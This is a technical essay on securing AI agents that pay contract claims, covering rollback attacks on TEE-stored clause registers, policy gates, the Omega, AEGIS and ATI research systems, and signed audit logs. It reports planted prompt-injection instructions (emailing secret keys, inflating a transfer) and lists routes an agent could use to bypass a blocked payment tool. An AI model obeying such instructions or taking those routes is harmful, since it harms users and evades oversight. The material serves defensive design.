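Version 3 has no end date because nobody knew in January when version 4 would replace it. Its period ends when version 4's begins. The predecessor field links the records into a chain, called the register here, so removing or changing a record in the middle breaks a link. Removing records from the end breaks no link, however, and without version 4's record, version 3 appears to apply indefinitely.

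### Choosing between version 3 and version 4

Among the versions that cover the case, the program uses the one with the latest start date on or before the day the truck collected the load.

The truck collected the vaccines on 29 September. Version 4 takes effect on 1 October, so the program applies version 3. Its limit is 30 minutes above 8 °C, and the load was above that temperature for 42 minutes, so the carrier owes €400,000.

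On 3 October, when the load warmed up, version 4 was already the newest text. A program that always takes the newest text would compare 42 minutes with 60 and pay nothing. Every signature would be valid, the hash would match version 4, and the attestation would show that the approved program ran. The mistake is in the approved program, so a reviewer has to find it by reading the code that selects the version.

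| Date the program uses | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, 29 September | 3 | The carrier pays €400,000 |
| Warming, 3 October | 4 | The carrier pays nothing |
| Decision, 3 October or later | 4 | The carrier pays nothing |

The version record should therefore name the event whose date counts and the time zone for that date. A truck that leaves Paris at 01:30 on 1 October leaves at 23:30 on 30 September in UTC, which many computers use, so the choice of time zone would decide the claim.

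Selecting the version only requires comparing dates, so ordinary measured code should do it and give the language model only the chosen text. The program then writes the hash of the chosen version record into the action record, along with the hash of the whole register, the collection date and the source of that date. From the first hash alone, an auditor could tell which version the program applied, but not whether it was the correct one.

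### Old files with valid signatures

Suppose a second truck collects vaccines on 2 October, and this load also spends 42 minutes above 8 °C. Version 4 applies, so the carrier owes nothing. To obtain a payment anyway, the shipper's administrator replaces the register with a copy from early September, before the parties signed version 4. Both parties signed everything in that copy. The program finds no later version, so it applies version 3 and orders a payment of €400,000.

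This is rollback, and a TEE doesn't prevent it by itself. *Chimera* (2026) explains that a TEE can seal its data so that a program will detect any alteration, but sealing doesn't show that the data are the most recent. The conference slides for *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) give the example of an enclave that guards a bank balance of 300. The attacker sends 100 to one user and 200 to another, which leaves nothing, then restarts the enclave with the first saved balance and has 300 to spend again. The processor itself keeps no record between runs that could show the saved balance is old. The vaccine agent is even more exposed because it starts in a new virtual machine for every claim.

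Operators can cause the same problem by accident when they restore an agent from a backup. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and recover their state, warns that a restored agent may repeat a payment or regain a revoked permission. The agent may also word the repeated request slightly differently, so a check for identical requests could miss it. The bank in the vaccine case would catch the repeat because it compares claim numbers. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

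### Counters, logs and expiry dates

The remedies all depend on information that the administrator cannot roll back. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which relies on a monotonic counter. The program combines the hashes of all its stored data into one digest *D* and signs *D* together with the counter's value *c*. One counter then protects all the data, because any old copy contains a lower *c*.

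Matetic and colleagues tested the hardware counters supplied with Intel SGX. Each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in three days, and one that updated it every minute would do so in two years. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing the motherboard battery deleted all the counters.

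Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, the obvious choices for an agent in a confidential virtual machine, have no such counters. An operator could use a counter elsewhere in the computer, but *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker with physical access and cheap equipment can defeat the counters in some current laptops' flash chips. No manufacturer has committed to fixing the underlying flaws.

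A crash can also look exactly like an attack. If the power fails after the program has raised the counter from 7 to 8 but before it has saved the new data, the program restarts with the counter at 8 and data marked 7. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) adds that a counter normally belongs to one server, so moving the program to another machine requires help from a trusted party.

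**Replicated counters.** ROTE, the system that Matetic and colleagues built, stores each enclave's counter in enclaves on several other machines. After a restart, the enclave asks them for the latest value. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

machines. An update has to reach *n* − *u* of them, and so does a later query. Any two sets of that size have at least *n* − 2*u* = *f* + 1 machines in common, so at least one honest machine took part in both and knows the latest value. With *f* = *u* = 1, that means four machines.

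An update took only one or two milliseconds on a local network. But the protection fails if someone resets the whole group to its initial state. An operator who owns all the machines could easily do this, so the shipper and the carrier would each have to run some of them.

A program can leave freshness checks to a specialised service such as Nimble, which keeps append-only ledgers for other programs. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) reports that such services add 1 to 76 milliseconds to every change. The storage system it presents reduces this delay by confirming changes with an outside counter in batches. However, a crash can return the data to the last confirmed batch, and an attacker who controls the host can cause a crash at will. Batching would therefore be a poor choice for a running total of payments. A register of clauses changes only a few times a year, so confirming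 each change separately would add little delay overall.

The parties could also enter every version record in a transparency log. The program would then need every entry for clause 7.2 up to the present, because version 3 stays in the log even after a later version replaces it. To check that the entries are current, the program would also need a recent signed summary of the log. A dishonest log operator could supply an old summary, or give the program a different history from the one the carrier receives.

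**Short expiry.** The parties could re-sign the whole register every day, much as Turnkey does with its customers' rules, and the program would reject any older copy. This requires no special hardware, but it does require a reliable clock, because an administrator who controls the clock could set it back so that the program accepts an expired copy.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
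| Hardware counter | Slow updates and limited life in SGX | Delete the counter or attack the chip |
| Replicated counters | Several machines under separate control | Reset all of them together |
| Freshness service | 1–76 ms per change, and dependence on another system | Corrupt the service, or exploit batching |
| Transparency log | A request and a proof check for each decision | Supply an old or separate history |
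| Short expiry | Regular signing by both parties | Use the old copy before it expires, or set back the clock |

The vaccine contract has only two parties, so the program can request the register from both. It sends a new nonce to the shipper and to the carrier, and each returns its copy signed together with the nonce. The program uses the longer chain. Neither party can invent a version because each record needs both signatures, and the shipper cannot hide version 4 if the carrier's copy contains it. The program must wait for both replies before deciding, or the shipper's administrator could hide version 4 by blocking the carrier's reply. A party that expects to lose might refuse to answer, so the contract should set a deadline after which a person takes over.

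### Returning to an older text on purpose

Version 3 still applies to the September load after version 4 has come into force, so a rule that rejects every old clause would be wrong here. The register must be current even when it points to an old clause.

Parties may also want to restore an older version, for example if a typing error in version 4 allowed 600 minutes. Burke and colleagues object that earlier defences treat every return to an older state as an attack, although companies often have to undo a faulty software release. Their system, Rebound, permits a return if a policy authorises it, and records who requested it and why in a tamper-evident log. It added less than a second to the build time of simple software and under 5% to that of complex software.

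The Rebound paper also describes how simpler designs can fail when an administrator restores an old version. The administrator first looks at a list of available versions, but an attacker who controls the storage can supply an old list with a valid signature. That list may include a version the company has since withdrawn as unsafe. Rebound therefore protects the history together with the current data.

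A contract can achieve the same result more simply. The parties sign a version 5 whose record contains the hash of version 3's text and a new start date. The register is still append-only, and anyone who reads it can see that the parties deliberately returned to the earlier text.

### When the device is offline

The vaccine system can avoid the problem by leaving the decision to the server, because a recorder that only signs temperatures needs no clause. Other edge devices have to act locally. Suppose a truck spends days out of range, and on arrival a terminal inside it uses a release policy, which the shipper sometimes amends, to decide whether to unlock the doors.

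A notice period solves most of this problem. Suppose every amendment takes effect at least 14 days after the shipper publishes it, and the terminal does not use a copy of the register fetched more than seven days ago. Any version in force today has been public for at least 14 days, so the terminal's copy must include it. More generally, the terminal always has the right version if the maximum age of its copy is no longer than the notice period.

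The terminal needs a clock that the driver cannot set back. It also needs a protected record of the newest register it has received, or the driver could reload an older one. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* notes that commercial TEEs rarely offer the counters for this, and its Keyfort design adds them in software.

Urgent changes cannot wait 14 days. If the manufacturer recalls a batch, an offline terminal with a week-old register will still unlock the doors. Shortening the maximum age to an hour would reduce that danger but would also leave good vaccines locked in a truck whenever the signal failed. The ORPRG filing proposes refusing an action when the evidence is too old, or allowing only a restricted set of preapproved actions. For the truck, that set could include running the refrigeration and keeping the doors shut. Refusing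 everything can be unsafe. For example, a substation controller may have to disconnect a faulty line even if its policy file is out of date.

### An amendment during an action

Even an online agent can read one version and act after the parties have signed another. Suppose it selects version 3 at 10:00, the parties sign version 5 at 10:05, and the payment is scheduled for 10:10.

The version of a contract term that applies usually depends on the date of the facts, such as when a load was collected, rather than the time of payment. If version 5 covers loads collected from 1 November, the September load stays under version 3. But if the carrier lowers the maximum payment in its operating policy at 10:05, it will expect the new limit to apply to any payment not yet sent. Each version record should therefore state whether the rule depends on the date of the facts or the time of the action.

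The agent can include the register's hash in its proposal. Just before the payment, the policy gate, which evaluates the rule outside the agent's reach, fetches the current register and compares its hash with the one in the proposal. If the hashes differ, the program selects the version again. It can continue if it selects the same record; otherwise, it must restart the decision.

Retroactive amendments are harder to handle. The parties might agree in November that the 60-minute limit should cover all loads collected since 1 September. The carrier would then be entitled to its €400,000 back, even though the agent decided correctly in October. The original action record should stay unchanged, and the repayment should have its own record, so that an auditor can tell a wrong decision from a later change of terms.

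### Turning a clause into a rule

A program cannot execute clause 7.2 as the lawyers wrote it. Somebody has to translate it into code, and even this short clause leaves several questions open. The parties can settle them by signing a list of worked examples:

| Example | Result | Point that it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 minutes above 8 °C under version 3 | Nothing owed | "More than 30" excludes 30 |
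| Two separate periods of 20 minutes under version 3 | Carrier pays | The program adds periods together |
| An hour at exactly 8.0 °C | Nothing owed | "Above" excludes 8.0 |
| A gap of ten minutes in the readings | A person decides | The program doesn't guess missing data |
| Collection on 29 September, 42 minutes on 3 October | Carrier pays | The collection date selects the version |

The second result reflects a choice by the parties, who could equally have agreed to count only the longest period. The last example, which is easy to forget, tests how the program chooses the version rather than how it applies a given one, as the other examples do.

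A lawyer and a programmer from each side should go through the list together, because the lawyer may not be able to read the code and the programmer may not notice that a phrase has a settled legal meaning. Both parties then sign a certificate that contains the hashes of the text, the code and the examples. If anyone changes one of the three, the certificate no longer matches and the program should not run. The examples test only the cases that somebody thought of, so the reviewers still have to read the code.

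Some terms are hard to turn into rules a machine can check. Suppose clause 7.4 releases a carrier that took "all reasonable steps" to protect the load. The parties could replace this with a measurable test, such as calling the shipper within 15 minutes of an alarm. But that would change their bargain, because a driver who called after five minutes and then did nothing would pass, while one who spent 20 minutes saving the vaccines before calling would fail. Michelle Petigny, whose company is building software to enforce contract terms automatically, accepts in *The Missing Layer* that some terms are too ambiguous for this or need human judgement. A language model could collect the evidence on clause 7.4 and suggest an answer, but with €400,000 at stake, a person should decide.

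### The legal standing of the code

The Law Commission of England and Wales, a law reform body, published advice on smart legal contracts in November 2021. These are binding contracts in which code performs some or all of the terms. The terms may be written in ordinary language, code, or a mix of the two. According to the commission's summary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2021), contracts written only in code are the hardest to handle legally, because it may be unclear whether a contract exists and what it means.

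The commission concluded that existing law was sufficient. Legal Futures' *No need for new laws on smart contracts, Law Commission says* reports its suggestion that courts interpret a term in code by asking what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder". In the vaccine case, if clause 7.2 existed only as a program that takes the newest text, a reasonable coder would probably conclude that version 4 governs the September load, so the programming mistake would become part of the contract.

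The parties can avoid this by agreeing that the written clause prevails and that the code only carries it out. The Law Commission encouraged parties to state which takes precedence, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Smart Contracts*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, lists other risks to allocate in advance, including faulty data sources, system upgrades and coding errors. A clause that gives the text precedence also needs a duty to repay, because the money may have been sent before anyone notices the mistake.

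The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025), takes a similar approach. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because its terms are in code or draw on a data source that changes. Its guide explains that code often only carries out terms the parties have set out elsewhere, and that the model law does not change the ordinary rules of interpretation. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

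The model law also covers who is responsible for an agent's actions. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing them, and otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising result doesn't change the attribution. But an optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

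Suppose the shipper's agent wrongly tells the carrier it owes nothing for the September load. The carrier knows the collection date and has signed both versions, so it may well have realised something was wrong. But the shipper also has to show that it could not reasonably have expected the error, which is difficult if it approved a program that always uses the newest version. The parties would do better to write their own rule for such mistakes, as the article allows.

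Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act directly regulates smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, suppliers must control access, archive the code and transaction data, provide a safe way to stop the contract, and keep it consistent with the agreement it carries out. A contract for pooling the carriers' temperature records could count as a data-sharing agreement, but a claim over spoiled vaccines does not.

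Those requirements may soon disappear. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Frankfurt School (2026) reads it as deleting Article 36 and welcomes this because it considers the article impracticable. A draft opinion in the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) also refers to a deletion. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* instead describes a change in which suppliers would lose the present obligation and compliance would depend on harmonised technical standards.

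The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the Parliament can start only when it has agreed its own position, The Brussels Times reported the next day in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 36 remains in force until an amendment becomes law. Its archiving rule is worth following in any case, because a carrier that challenges a decision two years later will need the exact code and clause that produced it.

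## Checking each action before it takes effect

A misled agent can request a payment that clause 7.2 doesn't allow, even if it has a spending limit and the right version of the clause. To refuse such a payment, the component that holds the payment credential has to act as a policy gate. It checks the exact payment the agent proposes against the clause and uses the credential only if the clause allows the payment.

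### A rule for the vaccine payment

The gate runs in its own TEE, and ordinary code applies the rule. In plain pseudocode, the rule could look like this:

```
check(p):                              # p is the proposed payment
  if a field of p is missing, unknown or unreadable:   REFUSE
  if p.payee is not the shipper's account:             REFUSE
  if p.amount is not 400,000 euros:                    REFUSE

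  register = current clause register, from both parties
  date     = collection date of p.load, from the warehouse
  readings = signed temperature readings for p.load
  if any of these is missing or incomplete:            ASK A PERSON

  if p.register_hash is not hash(register):            RETURN TO AGENT
  clause   = version in register that applies on date
  if minutes above 8 °C in readings <= clause.limit:   REFUSE
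  if p.claim is already reserved or paid:              REFUSE

  reserve p.claim
  write the order from the checked fields, sign it, send it
```

Suppose the agent proposes two payments, one for the load from 29 September and one for the second truck's load, which was collected on 2 October. A forged delivery note has led the agent to conclude that the second truck also left on 29 September.

| Step | First load | Second load |
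|---|---|---|
| Payee and amount | Correct | Correct |
| Collection date from the warehouse | 29 September | 2 October |
| Clause version | 3, with a limit of 30 minutes | 4, with a limit of 60 minutes |
| Minutes above 8 °C | 42 | 42 |
| Result | The gate signs and sends the order | The gate refuses |

The forged note misled the agent but did not affect the gate's decision, because the gate never reads the note. Requiring the exact amount also prevents a thief from using up the credential on a one-euro payment.

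The gate writes the order itself because, if it forwarded the agent's message, the gate and the bank's system would each have to interpret the same text and might interpret it differently. For example, "400.000" means four hundred thousand in Germany and four hundred in Britain.

This gate repeats most of the agent's work, so the agent is needed only to read the documents and assemble the claim. The gate can do this because applying clause 7.2 requires only counting minutes. Clause 7.4 depends on whether the carrier took "all reasonable steps", so for that clause the gate could only check that a named person had approved the payment.

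### What a TEE adds to the gate

In computer security, a reference monitor is a checkpoint that every request must pass. By a definition from the 1970s, it must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify.

A TEE helps most against tampering, because it protects the gate from the server's administrator. But the agent must not be able to change the gate either. If the agent and the gate share a virtual machine with no barrier between them, an agent that can run code could rewrite the gate's rule after start-up without changing the TEE's measurement.

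A TEE can't ensure that every payment goes through the gate. Even if the gate holds the only copy of the signing key, the bank still has to refuse orders that arrive in any other way.

Attestation identifies the gate's code, but somebody still has to read it, which is easier if the code is short. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a reference monitor for agents written in about 350 lines of Python, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon. The monitor relies on the Python interpreter, several libraries and an operating system, and a fault in any of them could defeat the check. The vaccine rule is short enough to run in an SGX enclave, which would remove the operating system from the code that has to be trusted.

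### Omega

The research system Omega puts many agents and their policy gate in a single confidential virtual machine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed it for AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into privilege levels, so that code at one level can't touch memory reserved for a more privileged one. Omega's design uses three:

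| Level | What runs there |
|---|---|
| 0 (most privileged) | A monitor that sets up the other levels and protects the measurements taken at start-up |
| 1 | The platform, which controls the disk, network and GPU, and the orchestrator, which contains the policy engine |
| 2 | The agents and the language model, each in its own sandbox |

An agent at level 2 has no network access of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it sends a message to the orchestrator. The policy engine parses the message, evaluates the rules, and either forwards the message or returns an error. A rule can list the permitted servers, functions and arguments, limit the number of calls, or require the user's consent. The agent can't read or change the rules.

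Omega also combines the attestations of all these parts. The user verifies the platform and the GPU once. After each task, Omega returns a shorter report that covers the agent's code, the model, its adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), the policies, the input and the result. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can reuse most of this work. Attesting the input and output adds about 0.2 seconds.

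Bodea and colleagues verified the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs about security protocols. If the chips' own attestation works, a user who accepts the report knows that a genuine Omega system computed the result from the stated components.

To test the policies, the researchers adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They wrote their own attacks, simulated the tools, and planted a malicious instruction in the agent's context. The agent ran on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

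| Attack | Example of the planted instruction | Success without policies | Success with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email the user's secret keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated call | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resource | Read another file first | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Disrupted task | Add 1,000 to a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses to confirm |

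These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers knew the attacks when they wrote the policies. The test shows that the engine enforces a rule that covers the attack, but not how often an operator would think of the right rule beforehand.

The test also left out the barrier between the agent and the gate, because the prototype did not yet have the privilege levels. The researchers ran it without the measured start-up too. Nobody has therefore tested whether an agent that can run code could reach the policy engine. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would slow a task by at most 0.03%.

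Blocking a harmful call doesn't complete the user's task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks under normal conditions and in 71% with a planted instruction. Turning on the policies raised the latter figure to 81%, because a refusal gave the model a chance to try something else. The smallest model tested, with eight billion parameters, fell from 76% to 18% with the planted instruction, and the policies raised that only to 27%. A carrier using that model would be safe from these attacks, but many claims would go unprocessed.

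In the paper's evaluation, Omega was on average 7% slower per turn than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, although the introduction states that it matches unprotected systems. Messages between agents were three to seven times faster than when each agent has its own confidential virtual machine, while the introduction states that Omega cuts the delay more than tenfold. The savings are still substantial, with an agent starting in about a tenth of a second instead of 18 seconds and a group of agents needing roughly a tenth of the memory. Checking a policy takes 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model to answer.

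Omega does not defend against physical attacks, side channels or denial of service. Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check. The policy engine depends on a Linux kernel and a Python orchestrator, which makes it far too large to verify.

### Comparing an agent's behaviour with its job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that monitors what an agent does instead of waiting for requests. It addresses the risk that an attacker misleads an agent that has a legitimate user's full permissions, often across several projects. AEGIS gives each job a signed profile of the files, network addresses, programs and data volumes it may use. Software in each machine's operating system records the agent's behaviour and sends a signed summary to a verifier every second. If the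 behaviour doesn't fit the profile, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its file access, suspend it or end it.

The verifier also compares agents with each other. In one of the four test attacks, one agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out, so neither looked suspicious alone. In this small test, AEGIS caught all four attacks in each of three trials and raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, while four simpler defences caught at most two of the attacks.

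AEGIS took about half a second to detect an attack, by which time the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, enough to hold a 32-byte (256-bit) signing key. With summaries every 100 milliseconds, detection took 50 milliseconds, which could still be too late to stop a payment order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS limits an attack but doesn't prevent its first step. It could supplement a gate, but it requires trusting the operating system and the cluster's administrators, which a TEE is meant to make unnecessary.

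Nguyen and Husain's ATI is a gate for requests between organisations. It checks the caller's certificate, compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions, and then applies rules to every database read and write. The researchers simulated eight organisations in a single process and tried 14 attacks, using agents built on five language models. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% overall, and from 40% to 80% for the 11 attacks they ran at every stage. Four of the five models that judged the results were also tested.

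The identity and configuration checks worked best. Nguyen and Husain found that the gate stopped no model-swapping attacks until it compared models, after which it stopped them all. The rules on actions were less reliable. A rule against processing a transaction twice raised the defence's success rate from 15% to 75%. It missed the rest partly because it relied on a transaction number, which some models left out. The vaccine rule avoids this problem by refusing any proposal with a missing field. None of the checks targets prompt injection, and the gate stopped about half of those attacks with or without them.

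ATI also relies on the caller's own host to report which model and prompt the agent is running, and a compromised host can report them falsely. Hardware attestation could fix this, but Nguyen and Husain have not built it.

### Permission for a sequence and for a single action

Two individual Internet-Drafts from 2026 deal with the permission itself. Like Messous's draft on attestation claims, they are one person's proposals and not standards.

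*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a scheme in which someone signs a finite graph of permitted steps, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of attempts. For the vaccine claim, the steps could be to fetch the readings, pay the shipper and notify both parties. The graph would allow only one payment, and only after the readings had arrived.

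The draft is most useful when the outcome of a step is unknown. Suppose the connection drops just after the gate sends a payment order. The bank may or may not have paid, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. Under Schrock's rules, the attempt counts as used, and any step that depends on the payment has to wait until someone finds out whether the bank paid. Schrock notes that a signed graph doesn't show that the plan is safe, or that every route to the action passes through the gate.

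*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes two checks in different places. A protected component approves the action and issues a single-use permit containing the action's hash. The system that carries out the action, such as a payment service, then verifies the permit immediately before the action takes effect. It also checks that nobody has revoked the permission or changed the policy since the approval.

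Das has published a working version that passes all 58 of its own tests. In some tests, the tester changes the destination or another detail after approval, and the second check refuses the altered action. The tests show that the code follows the design, but not that a bank could fit it into its systems. Das also has patent applications pending on parts of the design, which anyone planning to use it should look into.

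### Singapore's framework for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) reports that SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. No action goes ahead until the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorised and assessed it. The framework also covers the records a financial institution should keep for later review.

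SAFR is a proposal. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future rules. Some vendors suggest otherwise. Affinidi's sales page *Runtime Agent Governance*, for example, describes SAFR as "mandating" runtime controls, but SAFR does not oblige a bank to buy a product that provides them.

MAS has continued the work since July, and by October it had released an open-source implementation for companies to experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). On 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a common "know your agent" protocol, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. A bank would use the protocol to learn whom an agent represents and what it is permitted to do. The carrier's bank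 could then confirm that the claims agent acts for the carrier, but not that the carrier owes the money.

### Gaps between the check and the payment

After the gate approves a payment, someone might alter the order before the bank executes it, or the carrier might discover that the temperature readings were false. The bank can detect an altered order by checking the gate's signature, but to stop a payment based on false readings, it has to check again just before it pays. The gate can set each order to expire quickly, perhaps after two minutes, and the bank can ask the carrier whether the order is still valid.

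Even that answer can be out of date when it arrives, so Schrock requires the system to measure the answer's age after receiving it, not when sending the question. This reduces the gap but can't remove it.

A payment might also bypass the gate. Das lists several ways an agent could get around a blocked tool, including calling the same service directly, using a command line and using a web browser. The carrier's account probably also has an online banking login, and Chia advised consumers not to give agents such logins. An agent with access to email could also write to the carrier's accounts department and ask a person to pay.

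The safest arrangement for the carrier is a separate bank account for claims that accepts only orders signed by the gate. The agent should have only the tools it needs to assemble a claim. Before going live, the operator should try to make a payment by every other route and confirm that each attempt fails.

### Rules that miss the harm

In Omega's transfer test, the user asked the agent to send $125, and the planted instruction was to add $1,000. A rule that permits transfers would allow $1,125 as well as $125, because the gate has no access to the user's request. Omega's policy therefore left the decision to the user. ATI has a similar problem with a request that reads private records from two offices. The request looks the same whether the purpose is ordinary work or building a secret profile, so ATI allows it and flags it for later review.

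A gate can separate good requests from bad ones only if they differ in their content or in other evidence available to the gate. The vaccine gate catches the forged note because it gets the collection date from the warehouse. But each extra source adds another party to trust and makes the gate larger, and so harder to verify. For a payment of €400,000, one call to the warehouse is clearly worth it.

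Small mistakes can also disable a rule. If a rule limits purchases by counting calls to a function and somebody misspells the function's name, the count stays at zero and the limit never applies. Every rule should therefore be tested with an action it should refuse as well as one it should allow.

### People who approve everything

Asking a person to approve an action works only if the person reads the request. Someone who sees fifty similar requests a day soon learns that nearly all are fine and starts to approve them by reflex. Agents make this worse by working quickly. Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore designed the SAFR framework partly because agents act too fast for people to oversee in practice.

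Das argues that approving a whole session, or most of the prompts in it, doesn't authorise any particular action. Signing the approval doesn't solve this. Schrock's format can include a hash of the material presented for approval, but the draft notes that the hash doesn't prove anyone understood the material.

The gate should refer an action to a person only when the rule doesn't determine whether to allow it, such as when ten minutes of readings are missing. It should display the payee, amount, collection date and clause version from its own checked data, because a misled agent would write a misleading summary. The approver should not work for the party that receives the money. The operator can measure how much protection the approval step provides by occasionally slipping in false claims, with payment disabled, and counting how many the approvers catch.

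### When refusing is dangerous

A gate "fails closed" if it blocks the action whenever it can't complete the check. Das's draft requires this for every protected action, including commands to physical equipment, and doesn't allow a timeout, network fault or uncertainty to count as permission. This is clearly right for the vaccine payment, since the worst result is that the shipper is paid later.

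With physical equipment, doing nothing can also cause harm. A system "fails safe" if it moves to, or stays in, the state its designers judged least harmful. Depending on the action, that may mean refusing it or carrying it out.

| Proposed action | What should happen if the gate can't decide |
|---|---|
| Pay the shipper €400,000 | No payment until a person has looked at the claim |
| Unlock the truck's doors | The doors stay locked, but anyone inside can open them by hand |
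| Switch off the refrigeration | The refrigeration keeps running |
| Reconnect a power line after a fault | The line stays disconnected until an engineer has checked it |
| Disconnect a faulty line | A separate protective relay disconnects it |

The relay in the last row is designed to bypass the gate, so it should be able to do very little. For example, it could disconnect a line when it measures a dangerous current, but never reconnect one. The agent should have no way to send it commands.

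An attacker can also exploit a default action. If a substation disconnected its lines whenever it lost contact with the gate, anyone who could block the network could cause a power cut. It is usually safer to leave the equipment as it is and let the relay deal with real faults.

Stopping the agent can also cause problems. AEGIS ends a job after a critical violation, which is reasonable for data analysis, but an agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence could leave the equipment in a combination of states that nobody planned for. Before the agent starts, engineers should work out a safe stopping point for each step and give a local controller the means to reach it.

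Schrock's graphs can include a fallback step that runs only if an earlier step has provably failed. If the connection drops while a circuit breaker is opening, the outcome is unknown, so the fallback has to wait. For payments, that delay prevents paying twice, but in a substation it could leave a faulty line live.

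## Signing records at the edge and checking them later

The policy gate counts warm minutes from signed temperature readings. The recorder that makes these readings spends days in a truck cab with the driver, whose employer would save €400,000 if twelve readings disappeared. An auditor may have to check the readings months later, along with the records that the agent and the gate made on the server.

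### Signatures, sequence numbers and hash chains

The recorder takes one reading a minute, or 1,440 a day. A separate tamper-resistant chip creates the signing key and never releases it, so the recorder's software can request signatures but can't copy the key. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the recorder's serial number, so anyone checking a signature can tell which recorder it came from.

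Signing each reading exposes changes but not deletions, because the driver could remove twelve warm readings and the remaining signatures would still be valid. The signed data therefore include a sequence number, so a jump from reading 798 to reading 811 shows that twelve are missing.

A hash chain also ties each reading to everything before it. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th reading with its number and time, the recorder computes

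*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is a hash function. Changing one reading changes every later hash. But the hash function is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can compute a new chain that fits. The recorder has to sign the hashes or send them somewhere the driver can't reach.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions. Each hash also covers the time and the agent's identifier, so a checker can confirm who acted and when without seeing the content. The drawback is that an agent has to finish its records in order, and copies that share an identifier have to queue.

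### Replacing keys so that a thief can't rewrite the past

Someone who extracts the signing key could sign a new version of the entire history. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed this in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their scheme, the device starts with a secret key *A*₀, and a trusted party elsewhere keeps a copy. For record *i*, the device uses *A*ᵢ to compute an authentication code, a tag that only someone with the same key can produce. It then computes *A*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ᵢ) and erases *A*ᵢ.

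Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so an attacker who breaks in after record 700 can forge record 701 and any later record, but can't produce a valid code for an altered record 650.

The trusted party can derive every key from *A*₀, so it could forge the whole log. Neither the shipper nor the carrier could fill that role in the vaccine case. Signatures remove the need for a trusted party. Every hour the chip creates a new key pair, signs the new public key with the old private key, and erases the old private key. Anyone can then follow the keys forward from the first one. This works only if the chip actually erases each old private key, which is difficult because flash memory often writes a new value to a different place and leaves the old one behind for a while.

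Proposals for agent records call for new keys much less often. Emirdag requires one at least once a year, so someone who steals a key might be able to rewrite months of records unless other people hold proof of the originals. Farley (2026) warns in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that once a key is compromised, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect.

### Merkle trees

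To prove with a hash chain that one reading belongs to a day's record, the recorder may have to supply a hash for every later reading, up to 1,439 hashes or about 46 kilobytes. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The recorder hashes each reading, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left.

To prove that a reading is in the tree, the recorder supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker combines them with the reading's own hash and sees whether the result matches the root. Since 1,440 is between 2¹⁰ and 2¹¹, the proof takes at most 11 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 352 bytes.

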